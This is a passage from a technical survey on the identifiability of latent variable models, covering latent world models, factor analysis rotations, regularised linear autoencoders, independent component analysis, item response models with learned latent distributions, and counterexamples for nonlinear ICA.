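Suppose a scene contains a tree, a robot and a ball, and the latents are their horizontal positions. Each position depends on its own past. The tree can block the robot and the ball, and the robot can push the ball. The first condition prevents the ball's learned latent from depending on the positions of the tree and the robot, because the ball influences neither. It also prevents the robot's latent from depending on the tree's position. The second condition prevents the robot's latent from depending on the ball's position, because the robot influences itself and the ball does not influence the robot. It also prevents the tree's latent from depending on the positions of the robot and the ball, because neither influences the tree. The latents are therefore identified up to componentwise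 maps.

If the robot also follows the ball, the ball influences the robot. The robot and the ball then have the same influences and influence the same things, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the encoder separates them. The encoder still recovers the tree's position separately. A sufficient condition for separating all the latents is that each one influences itself and no two influence each other.

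Observed actions give the learner another graph, with arrows from actions to latents. A motor command that affects only the robot is enough to isolate the robot's position, whatever the arrows between the latents, but the other two learned latents may still be mixtures of all three positions. Three actions with two targets each can separate all three latents if one moves latents 1 and 2, another moves 1 and 3, and the third moves 2 and 3.

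Varying noise is an alternative to sparsity. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024) assumes an unknown nonlinear transition function, a separate noise source for each latent, and a noise distribution that changes with another variable. For a drone, that variable could be the weather at the time of flight or the wind a moment earlier. If these changes are varied enough, the latents, the noise and the transition function are identified up to permutations and componentwise maps. The learned transition function is then an imitator of the true one through a componentwise map.

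*Meta-iLaD* (2026) treats a related problem, where the hidden quantity is what distinguishes one environment's dynamics from another's. If the environments vary enough, this quantity is identified up to permutation, scaling and translation. Giving the learned model too many dimensions does little harm, because the extra ones contain only noise.

### Training a model

Ahuja and colleagues describe which decoders are left, but they don't provide a method for finding one. They name three open problems. The first is which loss function to use. The observation identity suggests a reconstruction loss, but they think a contrastive loss might work better. The second is how to enforce bijectivity, which is hard because there is no general way to keep a network invertible when it maps between spaces of different sizes, as an image encoder must. The third is how to learn the mechanism and the encoder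 together.

Later work has made progress on learning the encoder and the latent dynamics together. *world2vec* (2026) trains both, then compares the latents of independently trained encoders after fitting the best affine map between them. It also measures latent rollout consistency within each model by comparing the latents that the dynamics model predicts several steps ahead with those that the encoder infers from the real observations. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) calls a model faithful if its encoder is injective and its dynamics model always predicts the latent that the encoder gives after a true step. A faithful model scores 100 per cent on rollout consistency at every horizon.

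This agreement is another instance of the imitator equation. For any bijection a, the encoder a∘g⁻¹ with the dynamics a∘m∘a⁻¹ also scores 100 per cent. A perfect score means that the encoder and the learned dynamics fit each other, which is possible with any choice of latents. Comparing training runs tests only statistical identifiability, so the case for structural identifiability must rest on assumptions about the dynamics. Some papers assume structural identifiability. *World Action Verifier* (2026), for example, takes the sparsity result of Lachapelle and colleagues as a condition in its own proof, and then treats the learned blocks of latents as the true ones up to relabelling.

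## Linear decoders: factor analysis, linear autoencoders and independent component analysis

Many data sets have no order in time. If a thousand students sit the same exams, their results are independent draws, and no law of motion connects one student's scores to the next. The oldest models of hidden variables for such data use a linear decoder,

x = Wz + μ,

where the entry in row i and column j of the matrix W is the contribution of latent j to observed quantity i. If two injective decoders of this form have the same data manifold, the map g̃⁻¹∘g between their latents is affine, and it is simply an invertible matrix when the latents have mean zero. Factor analysis, the linear autoencoder and independent component analysis all use nearly this equation. Which matrices remain depends on the assumptions about the latents and on the training objective.

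### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests using a few underlying abilities. The latents, called factors, have a fixed prior of independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. W is called the loading matrix. The model also adds Gaussian noise to each observation, but the example below omits this noise at first.

Under this prior the observations are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix WWᵀ. A Gaussian distribution has no other parameters, so two loading matrices are observationally equivalent exactly when they give the same WWᵀ. Suppose there are two exams and two abilities, and write the matrices row by row:

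W = [[2, 0], [1, 1]]

WWᵀ = [[2·2 + 0·0, 2·1 + 0·1], [1·2 + 1·0, 1·1 + 1·1]] = [[4, 2], [2, 2]]

Now rotate the latents by 45°, so that z̃ = Qz with Q = (1/√2)·[[1, −1], [1, 1]]. The decoder has to undo the rotation, so the learned loading matrix is

W̃ = WQᵀ = (1/√2)·[[2, 0], [1, 1]]·[[1, 1], [−1, 1]] = [[√2, √2], [0, √2]]

W̃W̃ᵀ = [[2 + 2, 0 + 2], [0 + 2, 0 + 2]] = [[4, 2], [2, 2]].

W and W̃ give the same covariance but different interpretations. Under W, the first exam tests only ability 1 and the second tests both abilities equally. Under W̃, the second exam tests only ability 2 and the first tests both equally. We can't tell which exam tests only one ability, however many students take them. Adding noise of variance 1 to each score doesn't help, because both covariances become [[5, 2], [2, 3]].

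Only orthogonal indeterminacy maps remain. If W̃W̃ᵀ = WWᵀ and both matrices are invertible, the indeterminacy map is Q = W̃⁻¹W, and QQᵀ = W̃⁻¹(WWᵀ)(W̃ᵀ)⁻¹ = W̃⁻¹(W̃W̃ᵀ)(W̃ᵀ)⁻¹ = I. Besides reflections, these maps have one free angle for two factors and 45 for ten. Requiring W to be lower triangular with a positive diagonal makes it unique, but the analyst needs some reason to believe that W has this pattern.

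### Linear autoencoders

A linear autoencoder has no prior. An encoder matrix V compresses each centred observation x to k latents, a decoder matrix W expands them again, and training minimises the squared error between x and WVx. Reconstruction is usually imperfect, so identifiability depends on which pairs of matrices reach the minimum loss.

*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) starts from a classical theorem by Eckart and Young. When a decoder W and encoder V minimize squared error, their product WV projects the data onto the subspace spanned by the top k principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The loss depends only on this product, and (WG⁻¹)(GV) = WV for every invertible matrix G. Squared error alone therefore determines the subspace, but determines the latents only up to an invertible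 linear map.

A common training practice reduces this family by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of all squared weights in V and W. With one latent and one observed variable, the pairs (V, W) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) reconstruct equally well, but their squared weights sum to 2 and 100.01. The penalty thus removes the freedom to stretch the latent and leaves only its sign undetermined. For more latents, Kunin and colleagues prove that V = Wᵀ at every optimum. Let D = WᵀW and M = GᵀG. Replacing V with GV and W with WG⁻¹ at an optimum changes the sum of squared weights from 2·tr(D) to tr((M + M⁻¹)D), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Since M + M⁻¹ is larger than 2I unless M = I, the penalty grows unless G is orthogonal, provided λ is small enough for all k latents to stay in use.

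Kunin and colleagues came to this result by investigating a 2018 theorem by Elad Plaut, which stated that the left singular vectors of a trained linear autoencoder's decoder are the principal directions. The symmetry under G makes this false for squared error alone. They found that Plaut's code used the weight penalty, and Plaut retracted the theorem. With the penalty, the left singular vectors do recover the principal directions, because the decoder shrinks low-variance directions more than high-variance ones and rotating the latents doesn't change these vectors.

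Unequal penalties make this extra step unnecessary. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, give each latent j its own penalty λⱼ, with λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ. If the largest penalty is below the smallest of the top k variances σ₁² > … > σₖ², every global minimum has the principal directions in order, up to sign flips. Every local minimum is also a global one.

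Two latents are enough to see the mechanism. At the optimum, the encoder weights for latent j have squared length dⱼ = 1 − λⱼ/σⱼ². Rotating both latents by an angle θ leaves the reconstruction alone and raises the penalty by

2(λ₂ − λ₁)(d₁ − d₂)·sin²θ,

which is zero only at θ = 0° and 180°. For variances 4 and 1 and penalties 0.1 and 0.2, the increase is at most 0.035, when the data have a total variance of 5. So the penalty does remove the rotation, but only just. Bao and colleagues found that gradient descent reaches the right plane quickly and then turns very slowly towards the right axes, and that the problem gets worse with more latents. The loss curve hardly shows it, so a run can look finished while its latents are still mixed. They speed up the alignment by adding a term to the update that rotates the latents directly.

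Other methods order the latents by training the model to reconstruct the data well from the first latent alone, from the first two, and so on. Nested dropout, which *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) extends to sparse autoencoders, draws a random cut-off during training and sets all later latents to zero. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, instead sum the losses for all k cut-offs. The best reconstruction from the first j latents is the projection onto the top j principal directions. Subtracting the projection for j − 1 leaves the contribution of latent j, which must lie along principal direction j. Only the scale of each latent remains free, and decoder columns of length 1 reduce that to a sign. Talukder and colleagues also require perpendicular decoder columns, but the argument holds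 without this constraint, and *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (2026) recovers the ordered components without it. If training uses only the cut-offs 2, 4 and 8, the latents can still rotate within the groups 1–2, 3–4 and 5–8, even with perpendicular columns of length 1.

All these results require distinct variances, because data that vary equally in two directions have no preferred axes in the plane of those directions. In experiments by Talukder and colleagues, the learned axes matched the leading principal directions almost perfectly and the later ones, whose variances were close together, slightly less well. *PCAE* (2026) adds that these schemes do not extend to nonlinear autoencoders.

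Unique axes are also not necessarily the true ones. Principal directions are perpendicular, but the columns of W in the exam example, (2, 1) and (0, 1), are not. An autoencoder with unequal penalties would give every analyst the same axes for the exam data, up to sign, but those axes would be wrong if W generated the scores. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, the model is statistically but not structurally identifiable up to sign flips. The axes also depend on the objective. When Talukder and colleagues replaced reconstruction with a criterion for separating labelled classes, the theoretical optimum became the directions that best separate them.

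### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the same linear decoder and also assumes independent latents, called sources. It learns their distributions from the data instead of assuming they are Gaussian. In the standard example, two loudspeakers play different pieces of music and two microphones each record a mixture. The task is to recover both pieces without knowing the mixing matrix W.

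The central theorem comes from Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994). Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, states it for two invertible mixing matrices W and W̃ that give the same distribution of observations, each with its own independent, non-constant sources. If at most one of the sources that go with W is Gaussian, then

W̃ = WPΛ,

where P is a permutation matrix and Λ is an invertible diagonal matrix. The learned sources are the true ones, reordered, rescaled and possibly shifted.

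In the exam example, the two loading matrices can become distinguishable when the latents are non-Gaussian. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each. They still have mean 0 and variance 1, so both matrices give the covariance [[4, 2], [2, 2]]. But W produces the score pairs (2, 2), (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (−2, −2), while W̃ produces roughly (2.8, 1.4), (0, 1.4), (0, −1.4) and (−2.8, −1.4). Scores from four students could be enough to tell the matrices apart. W̃ can reproduce the first set only if its latents are (0, √2), (√2, 0), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2), which are not independent because one coordinate is zero exactly when the other is not.

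The general argument rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Pavan and Miranda (2018) trace much of the theory of ICA to it in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*. The theorem states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose the learned sources are z̃ = Cz, with C invertible.

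1. Each learned source is a weighted sum of true sources, and the learned sources are independent. A non-Gaussian true source can therefore appear in only one of them.
2. If no source is Gaussian, every column of C has a single non-zero entry. Since C is invertible, it is a permutation with scaling.
3. If one source is Gaussian, the other k − 1 each appear in a different learned source. That leaves one learned source made of the Gaussian alone. If the Gaussian also appeared in another learned source, the two would be correlated, so it doesn't.

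With two Gaussian sources the third step fails, because two sums of the same two Gaussians can be uncorrelated, which for Gaussians implies independence. Any rotation of two independent standard Gaussians is an example. The non-Gaussian sources can still be separated. In a mixture of two Gaussian and three non-Gaussian sources, only the two Gaussians stay mixed with each other.

To find the sources, algorithms often use excess kurtosis, a measure based on fourth powers that is zero for a Gaussian. If w₁² + w₂² = 1 and the sources have variance 1, the excess kurtosis of w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ is w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂, where κ₁ and κ₂ are those of the sources. Two Laplace sources have excess kurtosis 3 each, and an equal mixture of them has 1.5, so a search for the most extreme value ends at a single source. Comon's theorem also covers cases this search cannot solve. Forré's example is a source that equals −a,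 0 or a with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, which has zero excess kurtosis but is not Gaussian. Two such sources are identifiable, but every mixture of them also has zero excess kurtosis, so the search cannot find them.

Gaussian noise of unknown covariance weakens the result. Forré shows that W is still determined up to permutation and scaling if its columns are linearly independent. But the data do not determine how much Gaussian variation comes from a source and how much from the noise, unless the sources contain no independent Gaussian part.

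### Why scaling remains in one model and not the other

In ICA, replacing z₁ by 5z₁ and dividing the first column of W by 5 leaves the observations unchanged and the sources independent. In the recording example, a loud piece of music that reaches the microphones faintly is indistinguishable from a quiet one that reaches them strongly. Reordering the sources and the columns of W in the same way has no effect either.

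Factor analysis uses the same equation as ICA, but its scale is not free. This follows from Xi and Bloem-Reddy's intersection theorem, which requires an indeterminacy map to take an allowed prior to an allowed prior. Multiplying a standard Gaussian latent by 5 gives a variance of 25, which the fixed prior of factor analysis excludes. ICA allows every independent source distribution with at most one Gaussian source, so it also allows the rescaled distribution. The table applies the same test to several choices of prior for latents with mean zero.

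| Allowed distributions of the independent latents | Linear maps that remain |
|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian, fixed (factor analysis) | Orthogonal |
| Any with at most one Gaussian, learned (ICA) | Permutation with scaling |
| The same, but with every variance set to 1 | Signed permutations |
| Laplace with variance 1, fixed | Signed permutations |
| Variance 1 and skewness 2 and 1, fixed | Identity |

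The last row has two latents with known, skewed distributions. A sign flip would make a skewness negative, and a swap would exchange the skewnesses 2 and 1, so only the identity maps the prior to itself. The distributions are rarely known this precisely. Most users of ICA set the variances to 1 to fix a scale, so the result contains no information about how loud the music was. If the observed variables follow a linear, non-Gaussian causal model without cycles, the causal order can also remove the permutation and scaling ambiguities, as Forré shows for a method called LiNGAM.

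### Choosing a rotation

Factor analysts usually choose a rotation that makes the factors easy to name, most often with varimax, which Henry Kaiser proposed in 1958. Varimax rotates the loading matrix, which has one column per factor, to maximize the sum over columns of the variance of the squared entries. The rotated matrix tends to have a few large entries in each column and many near zero.

For the exam loadings, the sum is 2.5 for W and 1 for W̃. Its maximum is 3, reached at [[1.95, 0.46], [0.74, 1.20]], about 13° from W. Kaiser suggested first scaling each row to length 1, which is the default in R, and this moves the optimum to 22.5° from W. All four matrices give the covariance [[4, 2], [2, 2]]. If the factors are Gaussian, varimax is therefore a convention for reporting them, and two analysts who use it agree only because they follow the same rule. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956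 that every rotation fits a Gaussian factor model equally well, and statistics textbooks have repeated the objection since, usually adding that rotation helps in practice.

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, explain why varimax helps. The Gaussian is the only distribution with independent coordinates that looks the same after every rotation. If the factors are independent and have positive excess kurtosis, applying varimax to the principal components of the data recovers the factors up to order and sign. Varimax uses fourth powers, like the kurtosis search in ICA. Rohe and Zeng rotate the matrix with one row per student or document. Recovering the loadings as well requires their entries to behave like independent draws from a distribution with positive excess kurtosis.

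An analyst can check part of this condition by plotting the components against each other. Gaussian factors give a round or elliptical cloud with no preferred axes. Rohe and Zeng analysed the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles and found streaks radiating from the centre, which varimax rotated onto the axes. They also prove that a factor has positive excess kurtosis if it is zero in more than five sixths of cases, so the sparse patterns that factor analysts have looked for since the 1930s are evidence for the condition. However, streaks don't establish that the factors are independent, and the kurtosis may be too small to use. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) works out when varimax succeeds or fails as the excess kurtosis shrinks or the number of factors grows.

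Even a successful rotation does not determine the sign of each factor. Rohe and Zeng choose the sign that makes the factor's skewness positive. This rule works unless the factor's distribution is symmetric.

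## Yes-or-no data with a learned latent distribution

Each answer on a multiple-choice exam is either right or wrong, and each pixel of a black-and-white image is either on or off. Models for such data keep the linear part of factor analysis and pass it through a curve that turns any number into a probability. If X_j is the answer to question j (1 for yes, 0 for no), then

P(X_j = 1 | z) = f(β_j + α_j·z),

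where f increases from 0 to 1. A common choice is the logistic curve, f(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The intercept β_j sets how easy the question is, and the loading vector α_j sets how strongly each of the d latents affects the answer. Given z, the p answers are independent. In test scoring, which statisticians call item response theory, z contains a student's abilities. In a variational autoencoder for binary images, z is the latent code and the p probabilities are the output of the decoder.

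Analysts often assume that z is Gaussian, which leaves z ambiguous only up to affine maps. But the distribution of abilities may be skewed, or have one peak for each of two groups of students, and assuming the wrong distribution can bias the estimates of α and β. Many newer methods therefore learn the latent distribution G together with the other parameters. Cui and Xu (2026) show in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* that, with G learned this way, the data from any finite number of questions almost never determine the parameters exactly, even up to rotation. But the set of parameters that fit equally well shrinks very fast as the number of questions grows.

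### Why the intersection theorem does not apply

The intersection theorem allows noise only if different noiseless distributions always produce different noisy ones. Here the noiseless quantity is the probability f(β + αz), and the noise is a coin toss with that probability. Consider one question with a logistic curve, one latent and α = 1, in two settings:

- β = 1, and z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The probability of a yes is then 0.50 or 0.88.
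- β = 0.941, and z is −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. The probability of a yes is then 0.26, 0.72 or 0.95.

Both latent distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, and in both settings 69.0 per cent of answers are yes. Even a long list of answers to one question gives only that percentage, so it can't be used to tell the two values of β apart. Xi and Bloem-Reddy explain that, in general, a single yes-or-no answer depends on the distribution of f(β + αz) only through its mean.

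Their doubts about discrete data in general have a similar basis: a distribution on a continuum has uncountably many averages, but discrete data provide at most countably many. This is too pessimistic for counts. Lopez, Huetter and colleagues (2024) proved in *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* that models with Gaussian latents and Poisson or negative binomial counts reduce to the noiseless case if the decoder is piecewise affine except for a final invertible function. In the Poisson case, the frequencies of the counts 0, 1, 2, … determine the average of e^(−tλ) for every t between 0 and 1, where λ is the random rate, and these averages determine the distribution of λ. Lopez and colleagues also found counterexamples for yes-or-no data, which disproved a conjecture by Khemakhem and colleagues, and they suspect that identifiability fails whenever an observation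 has a fixed, finite set of possible values.

More questions provide more information. If the example had a second question with the same α and β as the first, 51.3 per cent of people would answer yes to both in the first setting and 50.9 per cent in the second. In general, p questions have 2ᵖ possible answer patterns, whose frequencies give 2ᵖ − 1 independent numbers. An unrestricted G has infinitely many unknowns, but these numbers can be enough to identify a simple G. For example, with three types of student and ten questions, there are 32 unknowns (two proportions and thirty probabilities) and 1,023 numbers. Allman, Matias and Rhodes proved in 2009 that such models are identifiable for almost all parameters when the number of types is known and there are enough questions.

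### Removing the affine freedom

Cui and Xu first remove the ambiguity that these models share with factor analysis. For any vector μ and invertible matrix H, we can replace z by z̃ = H⁻¹(z − μ), each α_j by Hᵀα_j, and each β_j by β_j + α_j·μ. This doesn't change β_j + α_j·z, so the probability of every answer stays the same. Requiring G to have mean 0 and covariance matrix I fixes μ and restricts H to orthogonal matrices.

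Cui and Xu do not choose among the rotations and reflections that remain. Instead, they compare two parameter settings θ = (α, β) and θ̃ = (α̃, β̃) with a distance that ignores rotation:

D_p(θ, θ̃) = max_j |β_j − β̃_j| + max_{i,j} |α_i·α_j − α̃_i·α̃_j|.

The dot products are the entries of WWᵀ in factor analysis, and rotating the loadings doesn't change them. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the intercepts agree and a single orthogonal matrix maps one set of loadings to the other, as with the two loading matrices in the exam example. Under the conditions given below, a small distance also means the loadings nearly match after the best rotation.

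Analysts who need individual loadings have to fix the rotation in another way. According to *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025), they usually use the design of the test, such as which questions depend on which latents.

### Every small change can be offset

Suppose f is analytic and strictly increasing from 0 to 1, and G has a smooth density that is positive everywhere. Cui and Xu prove that, for every p and almost every θ, each parameter setting θ̃ close enough to θ has a latent distribution G̃, with mean 0 and covariance I, that gives every answer pattern the same probability as θ and G do. The exceptional θ have total volume zero and include degenerate cases, such as two questions with identical parameters.

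Assumptions about the skewness or kurtosis of the latents would not help, because G̃ can match the moments of G up to any chosen order for which they exist. Even the number of latents is ambiguous, because a model with an extra latent that affects the answers only weakly can give the same distribution of answers as a model without it, if the smaller model's latent distribution changes slightly.

Their one-dimensional example shows how to construct G̃. The curve is logistic, G is the standard normal distribution with density φ, and the new parameter setting shifts one intercept β_j by a small ε.

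1. For every non-empty set S of questions, let q_S(z) be the probability that a person with latent z says yes to all of them. The averages of these 2ᵖ − 1 functions determine the probability of every answer pattern.
2. Moving β_j changes some of the functions and so shifts their averages. The new density has to restore every average to its old value, and also keep the total probability at 1 and the even moments z², z⁴, …, z²ˢ unchanged.
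3. Multiply φ(z) by 1 + w(z)·h(z). Here w is a smooth bump that is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1, and h is a weighted sum of the functions from step 2, made symmetric around zero so that the odd moments stay at zero.
4. There is one unknown weight for each condition, so the weights solve a square system of linear equations. The system has a unique solution if none of the functions is a weighted sum of the others.

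The resulting density differs from the normal density only between −1 and 1, and it gives exactly the same distribution of answers even though β_j has changed by ε. A density cannot be negative, so w(z)·h(z) must be at least −1, which limits the size of ε. Each additional question doubles the number of answer patterns. The functions q_S are smooth and resemble one another, so restoring all their averages can require large weights of opposite sign, and ε must then be tiny.

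Cui and Xu measured this ambiguity numerically for a single latent by multiplying all the loadings by 1 + t and searching for a latent distribution that reproduced the original answers. With six questions, the search succeeded only for t up to about 10⁻³⁴. The ambiguity shrank similarly with the number of questions p when they moved one intercept or changed all the parameters in a random direction, both for normal latents and for latents with two peaks. With three latents, the ambiguity was larger at the same p. These searches followed only three directions from each true parameter, so they illustrate the size of the ambiguity but do not bound it.

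The Rasch model, a logistic model in which all questions have the same loading, is an exception to the theorem. For two questions and any z,

P(yes, no | z) / P(no, yes | z) = e^(β₁ − β₂).

The ratio does not depend on z, so it is the same for every latent distribution, and the data determine β₁ − β₂ exactly. In the construction above, this means the functions q_S are linearly dependent. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, notes a related 1983 result by Cressie and Holland, which suggests that estimates of the question parameters in this model converge even when the number of questions is fixed and G is unrestricted.

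### How fast the ambiguity shrinks

A model is asymptotically identifiable if the distance between any two parameter settings that fit equally well tends to zero as p grows. Douglas introduced the idea in 2001 for long tests with a single latent and response curves of unknown shape. His conditions excluded several popular parametric models, and He (2023), in *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models*, widened them to include most of these. Both proofs first transform the latent to a uniform distribution, which does not carry over to several latents, and neither gives a rate. Cui and Xu prove that, for all p above some threshold,

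D_p(θ, θ̃) ≤ C·exp(−c(log p)²)

whenever θ and θ̃, each with its own latent distribution, give the same distribution of answers. The right-hand side equals C·p^(−c·log p), so it falls faster than any fixed power of p.

The proof relies on the fact that many answers together nearly reveal a person's latent. Set aside the two questions i and j under comparison, along with a small group of reference questions, and call the remaining answers Y. These leave an uncertainty V = z − E(z | Y) of order 1/√p. For question i, define

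T_i = f⁻¹(P(X_i = 1 | Y)),

which depends only on the distribution of the answers. If V were zero, T_i would equal β_i + α_i·z. Its mean would be β_i, and its covariance with T_j would be α_i·α_j, so two settings with the same distribution of answers would have to agree on both.

Because V is not zero and f is curved, T_i is slightly off. For a logistic question with α = 1, an 80 per cent chance of a yes given Y, and a remaining variance of 0.04 in z, T_i is too low by about 0.012. The error is of order 1/p, and the reference questions make it possible to correct for it. Once Y is known, the answers to these questions are correlated only through V, so pairs of them reveal its variance, triples its third moment, and so on. The correction formulas also involve the loadings, which differ between θ and θ̃, and this adds a term proportional to D_p/p. With corrections up to order N, the result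 is

D_p ≤ C·D_p/p + e^(CN²)·p^(−(N+1)/2),

where C may differ from the constant in the theorem. For large p the first term on the right is a small fraction of the left-hand side and can be absorbed into it. Raising N shrinks the power of p but inflates e^(CN²), and choosing N as a small multiple of log p gives the theorem.

Cui and Xu do not specify C, c or the threshold for p, so a test designer can't use the theorem to work out how many questions are enough. With C = 1, the bound for 100 questions is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ if c = 1 and 0.12 if c = 0.1.

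The theorem also needs several conditions:

- The curve f has derivatives of every order that are bounded relative to its slope. The logistic curve satisfies this. The normal cumulative curve, another common choice in test scoring, does not, because its second derivative divided by its slope is −t, which is unbounded.
- The intercepts and loadings stay below a fixed size.
- Every direction in the latent space has a substantial effect on the answers, on average over the questions. This excludes the weak additional latent described above.
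- The tails of G are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. G can otherwise have any shape, including several peaks or a finite set of values.
- The number of latents d is known and doesn't grow with p.

The bound carries over to the decoder. Let m(z) be the p probabilities that the true decoder assigns to z, and let m̃(z) be those from an equivalent learned decoder. There is an orthogonal matrix Q such that, for all z within a fixed radius R of the origin, every entry of m̃(Qz) is within C_R·exp(−c(log p)²) of the corresponding entry of m(z), where C_R depends on R. Within this radius, the two decoders therefore agree up to the orthogonal transformation Q and an error that vanishes as p grows, however flexibly the algorithm learns the prior.

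Extra structure can remove the rotational ambiguity. In a bifactor model, each question depends on one general ability and at most one group ability, such as algebra or geometry. Cui and Xu show that only the signs of the latents remain undetermined if the analyst knows which group each question belongs to, the general ability is uncorrelated with the group abilities, and some further conditions hold. Under these conditions, the same bound applies to each loading.

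### Estimation without exact identifiability

Suppose an estimator based on n people's answers converges to a parameter setting θ† that gives the true distribution of answers. The distance from the estimate to the true θ is then at most its distance to θ† plus the bound above. Both terms vanish as n and p grow, so the estimates converge to the true parameters up to rotation. Standard confidence intervals also remain valid if the ambiguity is small compared with the sampling error. This condition can hold even when n grows as fast as any fixed power of p.

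The theorem covers only settings that fit exactly equally well. Settings that fit almost equally well can be much further apart, and finite samples can't easily distinguish them. In the two-question example, it takes about 70,000 people for the gap between 51.3 and 50.9 per cent to reach twice the standard error of the observed frequency. This difficulty is part of the sampling error, which depends on the estimation method.

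The latent distribution is harder to recover than the parameters. Cui and Xu compare two distributions by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. After a rotation, any two equivalent latent distributions are within a constant times 1/√p of each other, and p answers locate one person's latent with the same precision. This is enough to estimate averages of smooth functions over the population, such as the success rate on a new question with known parameters. With d ≥ 3 latents, the error would be of order n^(−1/d) even if we observed n people's latents directly, so the ambiguity is negligible once p is much larger than n^(2/d), which is 100 for 10,000 people and four latents.

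These guarantees hold only if the estimator converges to an equivalent setting. Existing methods learn G with splines, mixtures or normalizing flows (invertible neural networks that reshape a simple distribution). Their developers report accurate estimates but don't prove convergence. Cui and Xu say important next steps are to prove convergence and to find a way to compute the ambiguity for a test of a given length.

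## Unrestricted nonlinear decoders with independent latents

The pixels of a photograph are not weighted sums of an object's position and size, so image models usually replace the linear decoder with a neural network that can approximate almost any smooth function. Linear independent component analysis recovers independent, non-Gaussian latents up to permutation and scaling. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if nothing limits the decoder, infinitely many encoders produce independent latents from the same data, so independence is no longer enough to identify the true ones.

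Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, then z₁³ and exp(z₂) are too, so independence can identify the latents at best up to componentwise maps. More seriously, latents can be independent of each other and still mix the true ones. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, therefore distinguish finding independent components from finding the original sources. Linear independent component analysis does both at once. With a nonlinear decoder, independent components always exist, but they may bear little relation to the sources.

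### Rotating by an angle that depends on distance

Let two latents have a standard Gaussian prior, and let r be the distance of the point z = (z₁, z₂) from the origin. Choose any smooth function h and rotate each point by the angle h(r):

a(z) = (z₁·cos h(r) − z₂·sin h(r), z₁·sin h(r) + z₂·cos h(r)).

This map is a bijection, because a rotation doesn't change r and rotating by −h(r) undoes it. It also carries the prior to itself, for two reasons:

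- It preserves density. The Gaussian density, exp(−r²/2)/2π, depends only on r, so it is the same at z and at a(z).
- It preserves area. In polar coordinates the map takes (r, φ) to (r, φ + h(r)). Its matrix of partial derivatives is [[1, 0], [h′(r), 1]], which has determinant 1, and the area element r·dr·dφ depends only on r. Neighbouring rings slide past each other without stretching.

So a is an automorphism of the prior, and the encoder a∘g⁻¹ with the decoder g∘a⁻¹ produces the same distribution of observations as the true pair. This holds for every smooth function h, whereas in factor analysis h has to be constant because the decoder is linear. By the intersection theorem of Xi and Bloem-Reddy, when the prior is fixed and the decoder can be any smooth bijection, the indeterminacy maps are exactly the smooth automorphisms of the prior.

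Suppose z₁ is an object's horizontal position, z₂ is its size, and h(r) = 90°·r. If the object moves while its size stays at z₂ = 0, the true and learned latents are as follows.

| True latents | Learned latents |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (0, −3) |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

The learned "size" rises, returns to zero and then becomes negative, although the object's size never changes. Relabelling or rescaling the two axes does not fix this.

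### Other independent priors

The same idea works for a uniform prior on a square. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, restate a version from Hyvärinen and Pajunen in which the rotation acts inside a disc within the square and shrinks to zero at the disc's edge. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) contains a similar counterexample. One can apply many such rotations in sequence around different centres. These maps leave points near the border of the square fixed, so even knowing the true latents of every observation near the border would not determine the decoder in the interior.

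For other independent priors, a general recipe is what *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the rotated-Gaussian map. Let F_j be the cumulative distribution function of latent j, so F_j(z_j) is the probability that the latent is at most z_j, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

1. Replace each latent z_j by Φ⁻¹(F_j(z_j)). The results are independent standard Gaussians.
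2. Rotate them, by a fixed angle or by one that depends on distance.
3. Apply Φ to each coordinate and then F_j⁻¹, which restores the original prior.

Suppose two latents are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation angle is 45°. The normal quantile function maps the point (0.9, 0.5) to (1.28, 0), the rotation maps that to (0.91, 0.91), and the normal CDF maps that to (0.82, 0.82). The point (0.5, 0.5) ends where it started. The two points differ only in the first true latent, but they differ in both learned latents. Because the combined map is nonlinear, a flexible network can undo it but a linear decoder can't. Non-Gaussian latents therefore no longer help with identifiability when the decoder is unrestricted.

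### The Darmois construction

The constructions so far start from the true latents. A second one, named after the statistician Georges Darmois, needs only the observations. The first learned latent is the cumulative probability of x₁, and each later one is the cumulative probability of the next observed variable given the earlier ones:

z̃₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), z̃₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), and so on.

z̃₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of both x₁ and the other learned latent, z̃₁.

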